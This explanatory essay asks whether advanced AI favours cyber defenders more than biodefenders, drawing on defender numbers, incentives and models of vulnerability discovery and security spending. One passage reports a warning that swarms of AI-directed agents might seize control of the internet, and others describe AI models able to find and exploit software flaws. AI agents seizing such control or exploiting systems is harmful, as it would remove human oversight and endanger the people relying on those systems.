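# Defender numbers, budgets and incentives in cybersecurity and biodefense under advanced AI

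## The argument that AI favors cyber defenders but not biological ones

Cybersecurity protects computer systems from people who would steal from them, spy on them or shut them down. Biodefense protects a population from disease that someone spreads on purpose, and most of its tools also work against natural outbreaks. An AI model that writes software well can also find flaws in it, and one that is capable in biology could help a vaccine designer or someone planning an attack. Several writers expect, or at least hope, that defenders can keep pace in computing, but they are much less hopeful about biology.

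One reason is that a contagious germ multiplies while the response to it is still being organized. Another is that the two fields' defenders differ in number, budgets, incentives and freedom to act. Nearly every organization with a computer system has a reason to protect it and can now buy AI tools to help. Biodefense has no comparably large group of owners protecting their own systems. Governments pay for much of it, and public health staff carry it out.

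### A bank and a city

Suppose a bank runs an AI tool over the software behind its customer accounts, and it detects what looks like a flaw that would let an outsider read customers' balances. The bank owns the system and would lose money and customers if thieves got in first, so it treats the search as an ordinary business expense. Its engineers can check that the flaw is real, fix the code and install the new version without outside permission.

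Something close to this is already happening. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from public release because it could exploit flaws in critical software, and invited a group of large companies to test it on their own defenses. Observer's *Wall Street CEOs' First Reactions to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) lists JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Google and Nvidia among them and reports $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. "We spend a lot of money. We've got top experts," JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts. He also said that banks connect to exchanges and other outside systems, which add risks of their own. The simple case leaves out these risks, and a bank cannot rewrite an exchange's software.

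In a hypothetical city, the health department runs an AI tool on genetic material from sewage and patient samples, and the tool flags a pathogen that matches nothing on record. Nobody owns this problem the way the bank owns its software, because the pathogen is in the bodies of residents, some of whom have since traveled elsewhere. The city pays for the testing, perhaps with a national grant, but much of the benefit of an early warning goes to people in other places who pay the city nothing.

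Authority to act is also divided. A health officer can order more tests, and hospitals can isolate patients. But if the city needs a new drug, a company has to develop and manufacture it, a national regulator has to authorize it, and residents have to agree to take it. The city's tool may be as accurate as the bank's, but the people who receive its report control only a small part of the response.

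### The terms of the argument

A system *owner* is the person or organization that controls a computer system and may change it. An *operator* is whoever runs a defensive tool and acts on what it reports. The bank is both, but different organizations often fill the two roles. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that the target of an attack may buy its antivirus software from one company and its protection against floods of junk traffic from another. In the city, the health department operates the tool, but no one is an owner in the way the bank is.

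A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a *patch* is a change to the software that removes it. A patch protects only the systems on which someone has installed it, so attackers can keep using the flaw against the rest. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, says in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that after developers publish a fix, every user has to install it, which can take months.

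*Biosurveillance*, such as the city's sewage testing, is the collection and analysis of health, laboratory and environmental data to detect outbreaks. A *medical countermeasure* is a vaccine, drug, antibody or diagnostic test for use against a biological threat.

In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A bank that leaves a security flaw unfixed exposes its customers as well as itself, and a city that catches an outbreak early spares its neighbors. A *public good* benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Early warning of an epidemic fits this definition well, because once the city has announced the outbreak, everyone can take precautions, including those who paid nothing towards the testing.

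Writers use the phrase *offense-defense balance* to mean different things. It comes from international relations, where Robert Jervis proposed it in 1978 as a way to think about when states go to war. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, each side has less reason to strike first. A common rule of thumb in land warfare is that an invader needs about three times the defender's force. Lohn notes that many people believe the attacker has the advantage in cyber conflict, though scholars have reached no consensus. He finds the phrase applied to spending, the damage attacks do, the power to coerce and the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords, and he doubts that a single definition is feasible or desirable.

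In an argument about money and staff, "favors" is most useful as a statement about relative cost, meaning how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Moulange uses a similar idea in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* when he calls biology "offence-dominant", meaning that causing harm takes much less effort than defending against it. Relative cost is hard to measure. Lohn and several co-authors gathered cost estimates for offensive cyber operations and found that they differed by a factor of a million.

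### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Defenders far outnumber attackers.** Almost every firm, agency and household has systems to protect, while few people try to break into them. This supports the claim that defensive effort, added up across society, can exceed offensive effort.
2. **Defenders have money.** This supports the claim that they can afford better models, more computing power and more thorough searches than most attackers can.
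3. **Defenders gain from protecting their own systems.** This supports the claim that they will spend the money unprompted, without a government to order it or pay for it.
4. **AI turns money into defensive labor.** This supports the claim that a shortage of skilled security staff will matter less, because an organization can rent the skill.
5. **Defenders can act on what the AI finds.** This supports the claim that more discoveries will mean fewer usable flaws, and not just a longer list of known ones.
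6. **Biodefense lacks most of these conditions.** This supports the claim that equal progress in AI will help biological defenders less, unless somebody deliberately supplies the missing money, motives and operators.

The argument needs all of the first five premises to hold. A company with a large budget and an excellent AI tool is still exposed if it cannot take its machines offline to install a patch. A small business might be free to change its systems but never check them for flaws. Having many defenders is not enough either, because owners who neglect their own systems are easy targets.

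The sixth premise is only that the link between having the problem, paying for the remedy and carrying it out is weaker in biology than in computing. This fairly modest comparison is consistent with governments having money for biodefense and drug companies being able to profit from vaccines. It is also separate from the other five premises, since a reader could accept that biodefense is badly placed and still doubt that cyber defenders are well placed.

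People who disagree about the argument's conclusion accept some of the same premises. PauseAI grants the first, writing that "by far most people are on the defense side" when someone discovers a vulnerability, but then lists the attackers' advantages. The fourth premise may have the widest support. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes AI as giving far more people the ability to do defensive work that used to be complex. Lohn goes further, saying that if AI with expert-level skill became widely available, every organization could harden its systems as well as the best-defended large companies do now. A small firm might even become a harder target than a large one, since it has fewer systems to attack.

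### Where the main authors stand

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), comes closest to stating the first premise word for word. His paper has a heading that reads "There are more defenders than attackers", and he reasons that nearly everyone has systems to defend. This is one of nine defensive advantages he collected from earlier writing. Others are that defenders design and can watch the networks where attacks take place, and that an intruder usually has to get past several layers of protection.

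Lohn also lists nine advantages for attackers. For example, attackers need only one success and choose whom to strike and when, while defenders have to keep their systems running reliably and work under more bureaucracy. He says he does not weigh the two lists against each other, and instead considers how AI might strengthen or weaken each advantage. He concludes that the cyber domain is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will help offense or defense. An executive summary from CSET comes closer to a forecast. It says defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the tasks that now overwhelm them and they can keep up with faster discovery of vulnerabilities, but it calls that outcome "far from guaranteed".

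Other writers lean towards the view that AI favors cyber defenders, with their own conditions. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that AI will favor "the defense eventually, probably", especially in systems that are easy to patch and verify, such as phones and web browsers. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *You don’t understand the offense defense balance* recommends making sure security professionals have the best AI tools instead of trying to regulate AI-assisted attacks out of existence. It connects this policy to "defensive acceleration", Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's program for advancing protective technologies.

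Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) limits the optimistic case to a minority of firms. Some well-equipped companies may manage formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified. Most firms are what Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow good practice.

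Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discusses both fields and draws the plainest distinction between them. His company sells the kind of model at issue, so he has a commercial stake in the answer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he names biology as the area that worries him most. He lists defenses worth building, including early detection, air purification, rapid vaccine development and better protective equipment, but warns that "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited". He argues that biological agents spread by themselves, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organized quickly across large numbers of people. He allows that future technology could shift the balance. Until then, he would rely mainly on prevention, including safeguards on AI models.

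Those safeguards also involve an externality, because the company pays for protection that benefits the public. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons, and they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. Amodei observes that a competitor can save money by leaving the classifiers out.

The same essay is cautiously more hopeful about cyberattacks. Amodei expects AI-led attacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat to computer systems around the world. He gives them less space because they are much less likely to kill people, and because the balance between attack and defense "may be more tractable in cyber". He sees "at least some hope that defense could keep up with" AI attack, and ideally outpace it, "if we invest in it properly". His reasons only partly match the six premises. The difficulty of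 organizing a mass response fits the fifth premise, on the ability to act, and the condition about investment fits the second and third. He does not base his argument on the number of system owners.

Amodei drew the contrast again in June, in a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, "because attackers have a strong advantage relative to defenders" and because a catastrophe could be much worse. In the main text, he presents Mythos Preview as proof that AI now endangers banks and critical infrastructure, and suggests that biological risks may soon follow. He also thinks faster drug approval could help biodefense, since drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline.

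Amodei's hopes for cyber defense depend on time as well as money. In May, Fortune (2026) reported, he said that Anthropic had identified "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and guessed that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind its own, which left defenders roughly that long to fix them. By September he was warning that a swarm of AI-directed agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet in as little as six months to a year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026).

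Many others share Amodei's view of biology. The research organization RAND, according to a summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, also finds that the field currently favors the attacker. There is sharper disagreement about computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. Its reasoning about biology resembles Amodei's: cures take longer to develop than new threats, and pathogens copy themselves before countermeasures arrive.

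For power grids and water systems, their main reason is "patch lag", the delay between a patch's release and its installation, which can last years or even decades. Some of these systems cannot stop running for an update. Others depend on old software because newer versions would not work with the rest of the equipment, or because the developer has gone out of business and nobody writes patches any more. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that AI agents can do the work of a skilled labor force, "effectively turning capital into labor", so they doubt the fifth premise, not the fourth. They consider frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, more resilient.

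Hendrycks and colleagues argue that technologies with both civilian and military uses should spread widely if they favor defense, but not if they favor offense and could cause a catastrophe. They therefore want to restrict access to AI systems capable of engineering weapons of mass destruction, and they reject the argument that developers can safely publish any model because AI favors the defender.

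## How the number of defenders affects security

The first premise, that defenders far outnumber attackers, is true. But greater numbers improve security only when something one defender learns, builds or fixes also protects others. If a thousand shopkeepers each lock their own door, they don't make each other's doors any stronger.

### How defenders help one another

Lohn argues that defenders benefit both from one another's discoveries and from the size of the market they form. When a security company finds new malicious software on one customer's machine, it can write a signature, a pattern that identifies the same software elsewhere, and automatically send it to all its other customers. Attackers also contribute to these discoveries unintentionally. Governments often spy on hackers, so the security software on a hacker's machine is more likely than most to detect a novel technique. Defenders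 can also study the tools that hackers share on forums and in collections such as Metasploit.

A large group of firms can detect an attack technique reliably even if each firm is unlikely to notice it. As a rough calculation, suppose an attacker uses the same technique on one firm after another, and each has a 1 percent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one firm has noticed is about 50 percent after 69 attempts and about 95 percent after 300. If that firm's report becomes a detection signature for everyone, the technique loses much of its value. But if the attacker strikes a single target, or changes the method for each victim, other firms can learn little from the attack.

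Having more defenders spreads the cost of developing security tools. A detection tool that takes $10 million to develop would have to earn $10,000 from each of 1,000 customers to recover its cost, but only $10 from each of a million. Lohn expects a market that large to produce economies of scale and competition between sellers, and therefore faster progress. He thinks defenders' larger budget may also have benefits, such as making seriously damaging attacks harder to carry out, though he notes that other writers treat the high cost of defense as evidence that attackers have the advantage.

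Lohn thinks that AI agents able to work reliably without supervision could give each target more defenders, but they could also bring in new attackers who lack the skill today and let each attacker run many agents at once. Counting people would then be a poor way to compare the two sides. Ten attackers facing 1,000 firms are outnumbered a hundred to one, but if each attacker directs 1,000 agents, there are ten agents for every firm. If attempts increase tenfold, defenders have to cut each attempt's chance of success to about a tenth to keep the number of break-ins the same. But each extra attempt also gives defenders another chance to catch the attacker and trace the attack to its source.

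AI may also give defenders more to protect. It speeds up the writing of software, which will probably make the digital world larger and more complex, according to CSET's summary. The summary adds that AI could also shrink parts of the job, for instance by reducing the number of network connections that need watching. Shared knowledge helps defenders less when a flaw is in hardware. Such flaws are hard to patch, so attackers can share information about them without worrying much that defenders will find out.

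### What happens when both sides search harder

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) built a simple model of what happens when AI makes both attackers and defenders better at finding vulnerabilities. They treat everyone with an interest in patching a system as one collective defender, so the number of defenders matters only through their total effort. In the model, the attacker looks for "zero days", which are flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about, and gets one by finding a flaw that the defender has missed.

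Let the software contain N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, with neither number larger than N. Each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of being one the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D)/N.

If a piece of software has 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, the attacker finds 100p flaws on average. The defenders miss a fraction (1 − p) of those on average, which leaves the attacker 100p(1 − p) usable flaws.

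| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Usable flaws the attacker expects | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | about 1 | about 63% |
| 0.999 | about 0.1 | about 10% |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws. At p = 0.1, the attacker finds about ten flaws, and the defender has found only one of them. At p = 0.9, the attacker finds 90, but the defender already knows about 81 of them. Extra searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. In a shorter version for War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy website, they describe the end of the process, when the defender has found every discoverable flaw and the attacker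 has none left to use.

They compare it to a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because invaders go through the gap.

At p = 0.99 the attacker has only one usable flaw on average, but still has a 63 percent chance of having at least one, and one may be enough. Some attacks need several. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero days in Windows. At p = 0.99 the chance of having at least two usable flaws is about 26 percent, and of at least four about 2 percent. Layers of protection that force an attacker to combine flaws can therefore matter as much as finding the last few flaws.

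The same formula can be used to compare the attacker's costs with the defender's. Suppose each discovery costs both sides the same. If the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one that is usable, which takes 4 percent of the defender's spending. If the defender has found 90, the attacker needs to find ten, or 11 percent of the defender's spending. The attacker has to spend slightly more than the defender only when the defender has found 99. In practice the last flaws are usually the hardest to find, so getting to 99 would cost more than this suggests.

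Researchers disagree about where real software lies on this curve. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so defensive searching does little good and more searching by both sides would strongly favor attackers. The most sophisticated study of rediscovery that they knew of supported him, though not conclusively. His view fits the bottom of the curve. If each side finds 1 percent of the flaws, the attacker would probably never have found any given flaw that the defender removes. Amodei's figure of "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" can't settle the question, because the position on the curve also depends on how many flaws nobody has found yet.

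### Similar tools, new code and missing patches

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries overlap only by chance, but attackers and defenders who use similar AI systems may well find the same flaws. Suppose each side has found 50 of 100 flaws. With chance overlap, the defender would know about 25 of the attacker's flaws on average, leaving 25 usable. If the defender knows about 40 of them, 10 remain usable, and if the defender knows about all 50, none do.

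Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimized tools might well find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would favor the defender. But more searching could still favor the attacker at first, so they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They suggested collecting data on how often automated tools find the same flaws.

Lohn raises the same issue by imagining a strong defensive agent that finds and closes a million routes of attack, and a weak attacking agent that finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from some larger pool, the attacker needs just one route that is missing from the defender's million. Even a defender who had covered 999 of every 1,000 routes would leave this attacker one opening on average. But if the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has no way in. Two copies of the same model would probably find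 many of the same routes, though one side could still gain an advantage by running its copy for longer or directing it better.

Overlap among the defenders has the opposite effect, which a model with a single collective defender can't represent. Suppose 44 firms search the same software, each independently finds ten of its 100 flaws, and they pool the results. Together they will find about 99. If all 44 run the same tool and find the same ten flaws, they will know no more than one firm would. Having many defenders helps most when they search in different ways and at least one searches the way the attacker does.

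The model also leaves out timing, so a flaw that both sides find counts as safe even if the attacker finds it first. In practice, an attacker who finds a flaw a month before the defender can exploit it during that month.

The model also leaves out the new code that developers keep writing. Suppose both sides have searched a program until p = 0.99 and about one usable flaw remains. A new release then adds 20 flaws, and each side quickly finds half of them. The attacker can expect five more usable flaws, however thoroughly the defender searched the old code. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defense would have a decisive advantage if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws and do it faster than new ones appear. Lohn expects AI to produce more software, which would require defenders to find flaws even faster.

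Defenders must also patch the flaws they find. If the defender patches a share r of them, the attacker can expect 100p(1 − rp) usable flaws. With r = 0.8 and p = 0.99, that is about 21 flaws, compared with one if the defender patches everything it finds. With r = 0.5, the number rises steadily from zero to 50 as both sides search harder. So if defenders patch half or less of what they find, AI that improves discovery for everybody favors the attacker at every stage. The first premise therefore relies heavily on the fifth, that defenders can act on what the AI finds.

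Garfinkel and Dafoe's general account of when scaling eventually favors defense includes the conditions that fully protecting a weak point stops attacks there and that the defender can protect every weak point. They doubt that missile defense meets these conditions, because too many interceptors around a ship would get in each other's way, so more attacking missiles would get through if both sides fired more. They list pathogen attacks among the cases future work might consider.

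### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Treating defenders as a single actor is a simplification, since they are separate organizations whose efforts can combine in different ways. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists usually assumed the amount of a public good to be the sum of everyone's contributions, and he added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the result, as with a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the largest one does, as when many people try for a single prize that benefits the whole community if anyone wins it.

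Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these ideas to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defenses. If the city's safety depends on a single wall whose strength reflects the work of all its builders, it is a total-effort case. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, it is a weakest-link case. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, it is a best-shot case.

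In his model, each participant i chooses an amount of effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and receives a value vᵢ if the system works. The chance that it works is P(F), where F is the sum, minimum or maximum of everyone's efforts. Each participant tries to maximize P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, which includes only that participant's own benefit.

Under total effort, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride, benefiting without contributing. This is a problem for the first premise, because adding identical participants doesn't raise the total effort. A thousand identical firms would put in the same combined effort as one, although the ideal amount grows because more firms would benefit. In this model, numbers help only if the participants differ, since a bigger group is more likely to include someone with a high ratio of benefit to cost. The same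 is true in the best-shot case.

Under the weakest-link rule, more participants make the system less reliable. The participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of reliability for everybody, and a bigger group is more likely to include someone who finds security very expensive or gains little from it.

This is compatible with Hirshleifer's finding that the shortfall in a public good tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule than under total effort, and worse under best shot. Participants in a chain have little reason to free ride, because nobody else's strong link can make up for their weak one. But even when everyone does as much as makes sense for them, the chain can still be weak because one participant can't afford more. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the predicted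 differences in free riding in experiments where people contributed in turn.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, considers organizations that deliberately back up a key task by assigning it to two or more people, any one of whom could do it alone. Each person may leave the task to the others, and the system can end up less reliable than it would be with fewer people. Software that thousands of firms use could have the same problem if each firm assumes that another is checking it.

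### A thousand firms with one flaw, or a thousand separate chances of one

Suppose 1,000 firms use the same software library, a package of ready-made code that developers build into their own programs, and the library has a serious flaw. The flaw exposes all the firms until someone fixes it, but one fix can serve all 1,000. This resembles a best-shot problem, because a single competent firm, or an outside researcher with a good AI tool, can find the flaw and protect everyone else. Lohn gives Log4j and Heartbleed as examples of vulnerabilities in components that large parts of the digital world relied on.

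Now suppose that each of the 1,000 firms runs its own separate system and has a 1 percent chance of a flaw of its own, such as a badly configured server. On average, ten firms are open to attack. An attacker who wants to break into one particular firm has only a 1 percent chance that it is open, but at least one firm is almost certainly open to an attacker who will accept any victim. Lohn writes that a ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, can choose the hospital or school with the worst defenses. Simple scans of the internet already help attackers find such targets, so he is unsure how much AI would add.

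The security of the other 990 firms doesn't protect the ten that are open. Every firm would have to cut its own risk from one in 100 to about one in 9,500 to leave only a 10 percent chance that any of the 1,000 is open. Another 1,000 firms with the original one-in-100 risk would give the attacker about ten more targets.

When attackers are short of staff, each vulnerable firm gets some protection from the presence of others. If the attackers can attack only two of the ten vulnerable firms, the other eight escape for the time being. AI agents could remove that protection by letting a small gang attack all ten at once.

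After someone fixes a flaw in a shared library, each firm that uses it may remain vulnerable until it installs the new version itself. If 990 of 1,000 firms do so promptly, the other ten are still exposed, and the published fix may show an attacker where to look. The supplier can avoid this by running the software centrally or installing updates automatically.

Varian's short treatment of attackers suggests another limit on how much the number of defenders matters. He considers one defender and one attacker, where the chance of failure depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's cost of effort is smaller relative to its potential loss than the attacker's is relative to its potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the reverse is true, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps trying. The comparison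 depends on the firm's own stake, not on the number of other firms, and lowering both sides' cost of effort by the same proportion doesn't change which side it favors.

### Objections to the idea of a balance

All these examples assume that AI could greatly shift the balance between attack and defense. Skeptics argue that technology rarely does this, because most actors are both attackers and defenders. An invading country has to hold the territory it takes, and hackers need to keep other people out of their own machines. A tool that makes break-ins easier therefore helps and threatens the same people. Skeptics also point out that decades of major change in computing have neither ended cyberattacks nor let attackers take over, and that the rate of deaths in war shows no trend over about six centuries.

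A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that the lack of a trend hints at an interesting kind of stability, but describes it as less reassuring. Deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offense and defense, and a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the number of deaths, makes large swings look small. Losses from computer crime are similarly flawed evidence, because people put more valuable things online when security improves, so losses may stay about the same even if defense has become much easier.

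Some actors are both attackers and defenders to a greater extent than others. A government that hacks its rivals also has many systems of its own to defend. A ransomware gang has few systems and can discard them, while its victims may be hospitals that have never attacked anyone.

Another criticism is that there is no single offense-defense balance to shift. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, because each one depends on a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. In 2026, a critic of the "defensive acceleration" program went further, arguing that people who want to make technology favor defense often forget that each side in a conflict can attack. Suppose country A must spend three times as much to invade country B as B must spend to stop it, but B must spend only a sixth as much to invade A as A must spend to stop it. Multiplying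 the two ratios, 3 and 1/6, gives one half. Because this is below one, both countries have some reason to prefer attack, even though B is easy to defend.

The same critic warns that a better defense in one conflict can make another more dangerous. Something similar could happen among computer owners. If large banks become much harder to rob, thieves may turn to small clinics, leaving the clinics worse off even as a measure of total security improved.

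A partial improvement in defense might not even help the countries that make it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because they can keep the peace without spending much on arms. They do worst when neither offense nor defense has a strong advantage, because they spend heavily on arms and any wars are large. A strong advantage for offense makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and quicker, so a shift from there towards balance can leave both states worse off. This result doesn't carry over easily to private firms, because the states in the model can attack each other, while firms have very little legal room to hack back.

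### When a head count matters

The number of defenders that matters for any one system is the number whose work reaches it. A phone with a common operating system and automatic updates may benefit from searches for vulnerabilities by a large company, its competitors and independent researchers, and from other users' reports of attacks. More defenders can make the phone safer if they don't all repeat the same search and someone has a reason to do the searching.

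A factory may depend on a control program that one supplier wrote for it twenty years ago. The millions of people protecting other systems will probably never see that code. They might still help indirectly, because a larger market supports better general-purpose tools that the factory can buy. But somebody has to run those tools on this program, understand the results and change the code. If the supplier has gone out of business and the factory employs no programmers, there are no defenders who can do that.

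## Why owners protect their own systems, and why many do too little

A factory whose software supplier has closed may be unable to fix its control program at a reasonable price, but many other owners could protect their systems much better than they do. Owners gain from security, but a break-in often harms other people more than it harms the owner, who has little reason to take that harm into account. This weakens the third premise, that owners will pay for security unprompted because they gain from it.

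### Who pays for a break-in

A bank that loses control of its computers can't process payments. It has to hire specialists to find the intruder and repair the damage. Some customers will leave, others may sue, and the bank's insurer may charge more the following year. The risk of these losses gives the bank good reason to spend money on security.

Other losses fall on people who had no say in the bank's decisions. Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* lists some that follow a theft of customer records: stolen passwords that also open customers' other accounts, identity theft, and the resale of card numbers. The firm often suffers only bad publicity and a few dismissals. Sometimes the harm spreads far beyond the firm's customers. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, drivers across the South rushed to buy gasoline.

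In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax missed one old application when it installed an important patch, and intruders took records on about 148 million Americans. Three senior executives left, and the company paid at least $380 million in compensation, or only about $2.60 for each person affected. Equifax gets much of its data from lenders, so most of these people had never chosen to deal with it and couldn't punish it by going elsewhere.

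Most firms lose far less. In the British government's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Home Office, 2026), 43 percent of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Most of these were phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that looks genuine. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0, and only about one in 20 put it at £4,000 or more. Businesses can report only the attacks they notice, and a survey of this size can easily miss rare disasters. Still, a manager who judges the danger by last year's losses will usually see little reason to spend more.

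### How much security is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend if it considers only its own losses. Their model deals with one set of information, such as a customer database. Let v be the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing more on security, and L the amount the firm would lose. The expected loss is then vL. If the firm spends z, the chance of a breach falls to S(z, v), and the firm's net gain is

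[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

The firm should keep spending until an extra dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar.

The model assumes that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, and that no amount of money removes the risk completely. For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount for a firm to spend is never more than vL/e, or about 37 percent of its expected loss vL. Mathematicians later extended the result to many other functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model.

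A firm with a 10 percent chance of a breach that would cost it $1 million has an expected loss of $100,000, so it should spend no more than about $37,000 on security. The same breach might also cost customers, suppliers and the public $4 million. If the firm had to bear that loss too, its expected loss would be $500,000, and the most it should spend would rise to about $184,000.

The best amount to spend may be well below the ceiling, depending on how much protection the money buys. Suppose that each time the firm spends a fixed sum, c, the chance of a breach halves. Let k be c divided by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). The best amount is then k × ln(vL/k), or nothing if k is more than vL. For the firm in the example, this gives the following amounts.

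| Cost of halving the risk | Best spending, counting only the firm's loss | Best spending, counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | about $28,000 | about $51,000 |
| $25,500 | about $37,000 | about $96,000 |
| $50,000 | about $24,000 | about $140,000 |
| $70,000 | $0 | about $162,000 |
| $127,500 | $0 | about $184,000 |

A firm can get most of the protection it wants for a small sum when security is cheap, and it doesn't buy it when security is too expensive. Its spending reaches the 37 percent ceiling only at a price in between.

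The gap between private and public interest also depends on the price. At $10,000, the firm spends a little over half of what would be best for everyone, and at $70,000 it spends nothing.

AI could therefore narrow the gap even if no owner became more public-spirited. If better tools cut the cost of halving the risk from $70,000 to $10,000, the firm would start spending $28,000, and its chance of a breach would fall from 10 percent to about 1.4 percent. That is still above the level that would be best for everyone, about 0.3 percent. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't get better tools at the same time.

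The 37 percent rule can fail when a firm cannot buy useful protection in small amounts. If replacing an old system would cost $80,000 and remove nearly all of a $100,000 expected loss, and nothing cheaper would help, the firm should spend the $80,000. Owners of very old software often face a choice like this.

A firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable data. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of an imaginary appliance maker with several databases worth $100 million each. The firm spends $4 million protecting a database with a 60 percent chance of a breach, but only $3 million on one with an 80 percent chance, because the example assumes that the first few million dollars do more good on the more vulnerable database.

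Managers rarely know v, L or S precisely. Only 30 percent of the businesses in the British survey had done a risk assessment that covered cybersecurity. So the model is less useful for setting a budget than for showing why even a careful firm would spend too little from the public's point of view.

### Why the gap persists

Managers can add up their firm's costs and benefits correctly and still spend too little on security, because some of the harm from a breach falls on others. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that such externalities "may lead to rational underinvestment" by private companies. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson had already argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do.

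*The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, gives an example from banking. When an American customer disputed a card payment, the bank generally had to give a refund or show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore suggest that staff became careless because they knew the bank wouldn't take complaints seriously. A large security budget is therefore weak evidence that the owner has good incentives.

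Many computer owners had even less at stake than those banks. Around 2000, a typical virus used the infected machine to attack a company's website and did little harm to the machine's owner. An owner might pay $20 to protect their own hard disk, but not to prevent an attack on Microsoft.

Buyers could reward firms that take more care, but they usually can't tell which ones do. Anderson and Moore compare software to George Akerlof's market for used cars. Suppose 50 good cars are worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Only bad cars remain on sale, and the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers have the same difficulty, since even the company that wrote a program may not know how secure it is. Buyers choose by features and price instead, so a company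 that spends an extra year on testing may lose the market to one that doesn't.

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models firms that hold their clients' data. In the model, clients can't observe how much a firm spends on security, and firms spend too little even though they try to signal that they are careful. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of security or by making firms bear more of their clients' losses.

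Private incentives work well when a security measure helps the first firm that adopts it. Two methods of protecting network connections, SSH and IPsec, spread because a firm could use them internally without waiting for others to adopt them. More secure versions of the internet's address and routing systems spread less easily because each network gained little until many others had switched.

### When attackers were scarce

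Firms with poor security often escaped attack for years. Murphy and Stone attribute this to a shortage of skilled attackers. Until recently, most stages of an attack needed a trained person, and there were far fewer trained criminals than vulnerable firms. Many people with the right skills could earn a comfortable living at a software company instead, and the risk of arrest deterred some of the others.

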